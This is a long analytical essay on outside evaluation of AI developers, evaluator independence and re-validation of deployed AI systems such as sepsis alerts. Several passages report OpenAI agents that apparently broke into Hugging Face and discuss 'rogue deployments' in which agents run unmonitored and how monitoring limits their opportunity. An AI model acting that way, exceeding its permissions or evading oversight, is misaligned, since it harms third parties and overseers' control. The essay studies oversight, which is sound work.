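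OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee worried about a cover-up could hardly use this route. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI in a separate dispute.

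Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, will have access to a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI. They can read the models' unedited chains of thought, selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

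The most serious restriction in the agreement is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, though the committee will get the complete report. If OpenAI's tests failed to detect deception in a model already running as thousands of agents inside the company, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. Outsiders have good reason to want this information, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also doing internal work.

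### Whether the agreements keep OpenAI's promise

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Many safety researchers complained that the November agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar complaints. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and getting no good answer from colleagues about why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

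OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The agreements may well satisfy that looser pledge.

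The critics are right about employee-like access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to play down its own work. The lack of standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but an employee would not consider it normal to be allowed to talk only to approved colleagues. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still provide the promised access later.

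Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives that check as one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators. OpenAI's assessors may learn a lot about its models and still be unable to tell whether somebody ignored a warning, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in.

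In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. But within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

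### Assessing a company instead of a release

Most outside evaluations have been tied to a model's release, so they leave out its earlier use inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they were about to release anything.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each company also provided confidential information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its technology was improving. METR combined this information with its own test results and public sources. It then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies on which confidential details it could disclose, and published a single report on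 all four.

The public report is about "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run on their own without anybody's knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). A very capable model can be tolerably safe if good monitoring leaves it little opportunity, and an evaluator who tested only its abilities would misjudge it.

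The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, made minor corrections and added some information at their suggestion. But a company could leave the pilot without any announcement at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. If a fifth company had joined, expected a bad result and left, readers might never have known. The four companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

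Announcing the participants at the start would prevent companies from dropping out unnoticed, though some might then refuse to join. More frequent assessments would also help, because a monitoring system that works during the month a report covers can break the next. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The assessments would first cover how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned.

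### Why developers hold things back

Developers worry that an evaluator will pass their secrets to a competitor. An outsider who sees how one company trains its models could be working at another six months later. Reuters reports that the parties have discussed barring evaluators from being embedded at two laboratories at once. This seems reasonable, although it would leave fewer evaluators available when they are already scarce. They have also discussed having the laboratory's employees observe evaluators at work. Extending this to interviews would be a bad idea, because METR wants to talk to staff in private, and few people will criticise their employer in front of a colleague sent to listen.

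Some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. For example, competitors would like to know how much computing went into Claude Opus 4, and METR could not verify the amount in its 2025 review. An evaluator could check such a figure and publish only whether it supports the company's argument. Anthropic proposes roughly this approach for information it cannot make public. The public then has to trust the evaluator, so it helps if somebody else can read the full report. Transluce will send its complete report to the board committee, and a regulator with the right to read such reports would be a further check from outside the company.

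Customer data pose a different problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste in their employers' code. Evaluators rarely need to know who wrote a message, so a developer could replace names with codes, as the London breast screening trial did, or let evaluators run a search on its computers and see only the totals. From the totals, an evaluator might learn that 400 conversations about self-harm had ended badly, without reading any of them. Evaluators would sometimes need to read a sample of conversations, with identifying details removed, because totals are little help in finding harms that nobody has thought to search for.

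The security argument is strongest for model weights, because each extra copy could be stolen. Embedding evaluators in the company largely meets this objection, since they can work on its premises and equipment and no copy has to leave. A published report can also help attackers if it describes a weakness that the company has not repaired. OpenAI's protocols provide for a disclosure period before publication. Such a delay is sensible if it has a fixed end, but without one, a company could suppress a finding by delaying the repair.

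### Testing without an invitation

OpenAI and Anthropic chose all the evaluators described so far. Other researchers just open an account and look for faults. If they try to get round the safeguards, the company may close their account or, in the United States, sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

Software companies often offer uninvited researchers a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against those who act in good faith. In return for this protection, an earlier version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* required researchers to report vulnerabilities promptly, test only the systems it covered, and stop if they came across anybody else's data or the company's model weights. They also had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

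A policy of this kind suits a flaw that exposes passwords, but it may not protect someone who shows that a chatbot encourages eating disorders, which is not a security vulnerability in the usual sense. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that developers extend safe harbours to a much wider range of flaws, and calls for a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who reports it to only one company leaves the rest exposed.

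A company offering a safe harbour, however generous, can promise not to sue researchers but cannot bind a prosecutor, so full legal protection would require legislation. Legal protection also does not widen researchers' access, which for a closed model is limited to little more than sending queries. Researchers can examine an open-weight model's weights, remove its safeguards and retrain it without the developer's permission, but they still cannot read the developer's internal records or question its staff.

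## Whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they examine

Researchers who test a model without an invitation have no obligation to its developer, but they have access to little information. Evaluators who want internal records need the developer's cooperation, and some also need its money. Needing either gives them a reason to please the company, even if nobody offers a bribe or falsifies a result.

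### How honest evaluators become dependent

A company that picks its own evaluator can get a flattering result even if the evaluator is honest. Suppose five laboratories, using different but defensible methods, would report error rates of 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12% for the maths tutor described earlier. A company that knows their methods will hire the laboratory that would report 4%, and schools will then see an error rate half the average of the five.

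A laboratory that has been hired once also wants to be hired again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The effect may not be deliberate, since the paper also cites psychologists who suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

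An evaluator may also stand to gain from the client in other ways. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. They add that evaluators who used to work at AI companies may still hold shares they can't yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have examined. A researcher who hopes to join OpenAI may soften criticism of the company without thinking of it as a favour.

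### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much evaluators' independence matters, and how to secure it, comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant of the kind studied hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state's pollution board.

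The system had safeguards that resemble those in current AI proposals. The board certified the auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

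Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a reform on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
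- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% were. The auditors had put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the colleges' readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. Under the new rules this share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

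Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The reform therefore made individual firms more honest, rather than only attracting honest ones. Auditors under the new rules still weren't completely honest, since 39% of their particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

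About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. A plant that started at the average of 191 would still be at 148, far above the legal limit of 30, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limits barely rose.

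The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the improvement in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Plants had a reason to respond to more honest audits, because the board punished the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. The audits would probably have changed much less if the board had ignored them.

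The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise check on one of their clients. This suggests both the bonus and the checks helped, but neither comparison was part of the randomised design.

### What carries over to AI

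The experiment suggests that licences and rotation will not be enough to keep AI evaluators honest, because Gujarat had both and auditors there still filed untruthful reports. It also supports private evaluation in general, since the auditors who became more truthful were private firms. Some of these firms were still filing less truthful reports elsewhere, so their contracts mattered more than their characters.

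The main difference is that pollution has an agreed measure. An auditor and an engineering college can sample the same chimney with the same equipment, and the legal limit for particles is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, an administrator has no instrument for deciding which of them deserves the bonus.

Repeat checks would still work for the parts of AI evaluation that resemble chimney sampling. A second laboratory could rerun a sepsis alert on the same records and count the missed cases, or send a model the same 3,000 harmful requests and count how many it refuses. When the result depends on judgement, a bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator would reward evaluators for guessing the usual opinion. Under such a scheme, METR might have lost money for its unexpected account of why OpenAI's agents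 attacked Hugging Face. It would be better to have the second evaluator check whether the evidence supports the first evaluator's conclusion, and to pay both the same whatever they decide.

Another difference is that 42 audit firms were available in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. An administrator assigning them at random might have only two to choose from. AI evaluators also depend much more on the company's help than auditors measuring smoke do.

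### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

A public regulator can become dependent in the same way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do part of its work. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" checked for the FAA that aircraft systems and designs met its requirements, as AirInsight explains. Boeing continued to pay their salaries.

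Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* gives the death toll as 346.

After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing kept the test result from the FAA and the airlines. According to Business Jet Traveler, the investigators called the concealment inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule had required Boeing to share the result.

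The investigators also found several cases in which authorized representatives failed to give the FAA important information. One raised concerns about MCAS inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's engineers and managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

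Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. Before the FAA delegates its checks on a critical design feature, it must examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react. It also approves each new representative and assigns its own experts to advise and monitor them. Managers who interfere with the representatives' work can face fines.

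Congress kept delegation, and the representatives still work for the manufacturer. The law mostly makes it harder for a company to keep its employees' doubts from the regulator. An AI regulator short of engineers would also be tempted to delegate work to the developers' staff, and would need similar rules from the start.

### Money and friendships in 2026

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees for some of its work. It accepted no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, according to CNBC (2026), and it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. It can afford this because donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

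Even an unpaid evaluator wants the company to give it access again. METR's August account of the break-in embarrassed OpenAI, but OpenAI still signed a new agreement with METR in November. That is encouraging, but politicians and journalists were watching by then, and excluding METR would have looked bad. A less famous evaluator with an unwelcome finding might not be invited back. Reuters reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them.

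Anthropic pays Accenture directly to be an embedded evaluator, a job led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing an evaluation contract. But it also helps clients use Claude and benefits when those clients trust Claude, so it has a reason to judge Anthropic leniently even if the evaluation fee is trivial.

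Many evaluators consider such an arrangement unacceptable. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, states that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. It also rules out ownership by a frontier developer and payment that depends on the findings. The letter doesn't define "significant", but a joint business group would presumably count.

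The letter's minimum conditions for the evaluation itself are less strict. They would let a developer choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, two arrangements that the Gujarat reform abolished. The signatories do ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Anthropic has said that it is funding Accenture's work itself because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

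Donors can have conflicts too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that support the organisations evaluating those companies. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, has worked for both OpenAI and the charity Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test, under which a conflict exists if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

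Bak-Coleman doesn't show that a donor or a former employer changed any finding, and the argument is mainly about whether the public has reason to trust these groups. Donors could also bias evaluators toward finding danger. Some of the charities exist because their founders fear a catastrophe from AI, and an evaluator that depends on them may be slow to report that a model is harmless. Readers could better judge the risk of bias if evaluators published their donors' investments in AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman complains that the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, lets donors keep these investments undisclosed, and that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers.

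Some overlap in staff is hard to avoid, because people learn to test frontier models mainly by working with them. Agreement between evaluators with shared ties is also somewhat weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups. For example, a METR board member who was once its chief operating officer had earlier been a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI has engaged both organisations.

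### OpenAI's dismissals in October

Even an evaluator that is financially independent of a company depends on employees who are willing to talk, and the company controls their jobs. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers who later criticised its November agreements. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

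The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI had been investigating a leak about the design of its models and suspected the three of giving information to an outside researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, the staff found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation and has since hired him.

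OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In its 9 October statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, the company wrote that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It gave no details, because it generally keeps employment matters private. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved Signal, the app they had used, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed them.

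All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only orally, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni had shown Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI had authorised the contact and that he had removed company secrets first.

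Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself.

Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't fairly publish, since any company is entitled to dismiss someone who gives away its designs. Either way, the dismissals can weaken outside evaluation. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and engineers who don't know which messages led to the dismissals will probably send fewer.

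The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. The November agreement shows that it didn't. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why sharing it was a firing offence. They also asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

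Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. If the rules were written down, an employee could check them before sending a file, and a company that dismissed someone could name the rule the person had broken.

### Which remedy removes which dependence

People who want independent evaluators propose several remedies, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

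| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled levy on developers | The fear of losing one company's fees | The company's choice of evaluator, unless the fund also makes the choice |
| Assignment by a third party | The company's chance to shop for a lenient evaluator | Other business, shares and future jobs |
| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships with one client | The hope of work from other clients who like leniency |
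| A ban on other business | Consulting fees and joint ventures | The evaluation fee itself |
| Public funding | The need for industry's money | Political pressure, and reliance on the company for information |

Koivula and Tlaie would combine the levy with assignment, using a common fund to select and pay the evaluators. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An industry body would start the fund with voluntary contributions, so a company that disliked the results could presumably stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues would have legislators make the payments compulsory, and would bar both companies and evaluators from governing the fund.

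Existing institutions offer only partial precedents. American public companies must pay a fee to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. This shows that a compulsory levy can work, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert and choose the expert itself. That comes closer to what AI needs, because the firm pays for the review but doesn't choose who conducts it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

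Rotation looks weaker than assignment. Under the old system in Gujarat, an audit firm with a reputation for leniency could move on to the next plant. In AI, rotation would also remove evaluators just as they had learned how a developer's systems worked. It makes more sense alongside assignment, to stop one evaluator from examining the same company for a decade.

Banning evaluators from doing other business with the companies they examine is comparatively easy, and developers could adopt the ban without waiting for a law. Accenture, for example, would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and working with it commercially. The prospect of a future job at the company is harder to deal with. A rule that evaluators may not join a company within a year of examining it would help, but it would also make the work less attractive to people whom the same companies are eager to hire.

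Public funding ends an evaluator's dependence on the industry's money, but the FAA was a public body and still did not know what Boeing had found in its simulator tests. Changing who pays does not give an evaluator the right to enter the company or protect the employees who talk to it. That access and protection require law, or at least a contract that the company can't cancel after a bad report.

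Until legislators create a levy, developers could give up some of their control over evaluators' funding. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, so it isn't fully independent. But an AI developer that set aside several years of evaluation fees in the same way could not withhold them because of one bad report.

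## What re-validation during operation requires

Even an independent, well-funded evaluation applies only to the system that the evaluators tested and the conditions in which they tested it. Re-validation is how an organisation finds out whether the result still holds after either has changed. It has six steps:

1. Record exactly what the evaluators validated.
2. Decide which events will trigger a review.
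3. Monitor the system between reviews.
4. When a trigger occurs, decide whether the change matters.
5. Retest as much as the change warrants.
6. Continue using the system, restrict its use or withdraw it.

Few papers on validating AI agents focus on whether a validation holds over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 such papers by their main concern and found 14 on this question, compared with 105 on how agents behave.

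### The record of the validated system

A hospital cannot tell whether its sepsis alert has changed without a record of what it was like before. The record should include the software version, the eight inputs and their weights, the threshold of 6, the units the laboratory uses, and how nurses respond to an alert. It should also describe the patients and how the evaluators defined sepsis. Epic and the University of Michigan got very different results for the same model, partly because they defined sepsis differently.

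A product built on a language model needs a longer record that includes its standing instructions, tools and stored memory. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes identifying each configuration by a digest, a short code calculated from the files that changes whenever they do. A digest shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. A hospital also can't calculate one for a model that runs on the vendor's computers, so its contract should require the vendor to announce every change.

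An agent that stores memories changes its own configuration every day. The hospital can at least record limits, such as which tools the agent may use and what it may remember, and keep logs that show how its behaviour changes. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements.

### Four triggers

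The most obvious trigger for re-validation is a change to the system, such as when the vendor releases a new version or the hospital lowers the threshold from 6 to 5. A hospital that relies on this trigger alone will miss changes elsewhere that affect the system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital with several linked AI systems from different vendors. One estimates how likely a patient is to die or have serious complications after surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, and waits longer before raising an alarm if the first system rated the patient as low-risk. The first vendor retrains its system, which becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system, though unchanged, now gets scores unlike those used in its validation and may perform worse.

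A change in the surroundings, such as a new laboratory machine, cancer ward or treatment guideline, is therefore also a trigger for re-validation. Staff will notice a new machine, but probably not that their patients have slowly become older or that nurses have begun to ignore the alert. Software can compare the patients' average age, the share of missing temperature readings and the number of alerts per 100 patients with the figures from the validation. But these figures can shift harmlessly every winter, and they can stay the same while the alert gets worse, for instance if a new infection produces different symptoms.

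An incident, such as a death after the alert failed to fire, can expose a fault that nobody had thought to test for. But it triggers re-validation only after the patient has been harmed, and only if somebody connects the harm with the alert. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, an alert that catches 90% of cases misses five, and one that catches 80% misses ten. Doctors could easily mistake the five extra missed cases for ordinary late diagnoses.

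The last trigger is elapsed time. A yearly review can catch slow changes that don't set off any other trigger, but if the hospital holds it every January, a bad update in February could run for eleven months before the next review. The interval is also somewhat arbitrary, because software doesn't wear out after a year. American bank regulators dropped their annual review in April 2026, which is reasonable for a bank that watches the other triggers closely, but a hospital with little monitoring needs the fixed date more.

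### Small changes that add up

Suppose the hospital reviews the alert whenever an update lowers its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, by more than two percentage points. The vendor releases six updates, and each lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points. None triggers a review, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. The hospital can avoid this by comparing each version with the one it originally validated. The second update would then trigger a review, because sensitivity would be three points below its original level.

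Performance figures do not capture every change. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month. The provider also adds constraints meant to treat older patients more fairly and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, but doctors find that the explanations no longer help them talk to patients' families. Many doctors want a full reassessment, while the provider insists that it is still the same system.

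Ferrario would settle the dispute by checking whether the system still has the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same level of performance on them. New fairness constraints change the requirements, so the provider could not win the argument with stable accuracy alone unless it had planned the changes in advance. A hospital could apply this without the philosophical theory by logging changes and holding a full review after, say, every ten, however small.

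### How many patients a retest needs

Suppose the alert had a sensitivity of 90% when the hospital validated it, and the hospital wants to know whether it has fallen to 80%. The hospital accepts a 5% risk of raising a false alarm about an unchanged alert, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of patients with sepsis it needs is approximately

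n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity, 0.9, and p₁ is the lower one, 0.8. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. So

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 8.3² ≈ 69.

An exact calculation gives a somewhat larger number. Only patients who have sepsis count towards the 69. If 5% of patients develop it, the hospital has to follow about 69 / 0.05 = 1,380 patients and confirm what happened to each. At 200 patients a week, this takes about seven weeks.

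Smaller falls take far longer to detect. The hospital would need about 2,580 patients with sepsis, or roughly five years of admissions, to detect one of the 1.5-point falls described above. It could not detect the fall from each of the six updates separately, which is another reason to compare each version with the original.

Now suppose the vendor updates the alert every month. In four weeks the hospital sees 800 patients, about 40 of them with sepsis, and its chance of detecting a fall to 80% in the share of cases caught is less than two in three. If it waits seven weeks, its data cover two versions of the alert. With four weeks of a version that catches 90% of cases and three weeks of one that catches 80%, the combined figure is about 86%, and the hospital may wrongly conclude that little has changed.

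The hospital can work around this in several ways. It can accept updates only every three months, apart from urgent repairs. It can also keep an archive of old records with at least 69 confirmed cases and test each new version on it before switching, which might take an afternoon. This test will detect a faulty update but not a recent change on the ward. Seven similar hospitals could also pool their data to cover enough patients in a week, though the combined results could hide a fault at one of them.

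Repeated testing increases the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital runs the test seven times a year, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm even if the alert never changes (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30). Some statistical methods check results continuously and keep the total risk at a chosen level. deVadoss simulated one of them on a system that initially failed in 2% of cases. When the failure rate jumped to 20%, the method always raised an alarm, after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, the method raised an alarm in fewer than half of the simulations, even with 1,000 cases.

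The calculation for the 3,000 refused requests works for any failure so rare that testers may see none. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is close to 3/n. So if a hospital checks 300 discharge letters drafted by a model and finds no dangerous mistakes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the model's letters contain one.

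To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 letters without a dangerous mistake. If the hospital produces 400 letters a month and the developer replaces the model every month, the hospital can never show that any one version's rate is below 3/400, or 0.75%. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use, so 300 letters about routine hip operations are little evidence about a letter for a patient on chemotherapy.

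### Why an incident count needs a measure of use

An incident count means little without a measure of how much people used the system. Suppose the vendor of a sepsis alert receives 12 reports of missed cases in spring and 18 in autumn. If its customers monitored 100,000 patients in spring and 200,000 in autumn, the rate of reports fell from 12 to 9 per 100,000 patients. A regulator who saw only the reports would think the alert had got worse.

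American data on self-driving cars have this weakness. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but that the agency's crash data do not adjust for distance driven, so a company whose cars drive more miles will tend to report more crashes. Several reports may also describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. A hospital that encourages its nurses to report problems may likewise look worse than one that doesn't.

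One study avoided the first problem by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo rides with estimates for human drivers. The comparison still depends on matching the roads and conditions. For an alert, a hospital should record how many patients it monitored, on which wards, and how many times the alert fired. Often only the developer can add up such figures across all its customers. Waymo's access to its own mileage made the study possible, but the company was involved in judging its own cars, so Lin and colleagues want independent teams to repeat such work where they can.

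### When treatment changes the result

When treatment prevents sepsis, correct alerts look like false alarms, and the alert's sensitivity can also seem to fall. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis if nobody intervened, and the alert fires for 90 of them. Doctors treat these 90, and 45 never develop sepsis. The hospital's records now contain 55 cases, and the alert fired for 45 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 82% instead of 90%. The alert is as good as it was when the hospital validated it and has helped to prevent 45 cases of sepsis, but the test described above might well show a serious decline.

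If the vendor then retrains the alert on these records, the new version may learn that the warning signs in those 45 patients were harmless. An alert can also look more accurate than it is if it leads doctors to order more tests and find mild cases that nobody would otherwise have recorded.

Analysing the ordinary records cannot fully remove this problem. The hospital can ask clinicians to review a sample of patients' notes, without knowing whether the alert fired, and judge whether each patient was developing sepsis before treatment. It can also run each new version silently alongside the old one, so that both are tested on the same patients under the same care, though the old version's alerts will still affect what happens to those patients. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would give clearer evidence, but few doctors would agree to it once there is good reason to think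 the alert saves lives.

### Whether a change matters, and what to do about it

Only some changes need seven weeks of testing. If the vendor changes the colour of the message, a quick look on the ward is enough. If the laboratory replaces a machine, the hospital can compare measurements from the old and new machines and rerun the alert on a few hundred records. A new underlying model or a new group of patients calls for something close to the original validation. Whoever decides how much to retest should use limits written down beforehand, because people are tempted to call a change minor when a retest would be expensive.

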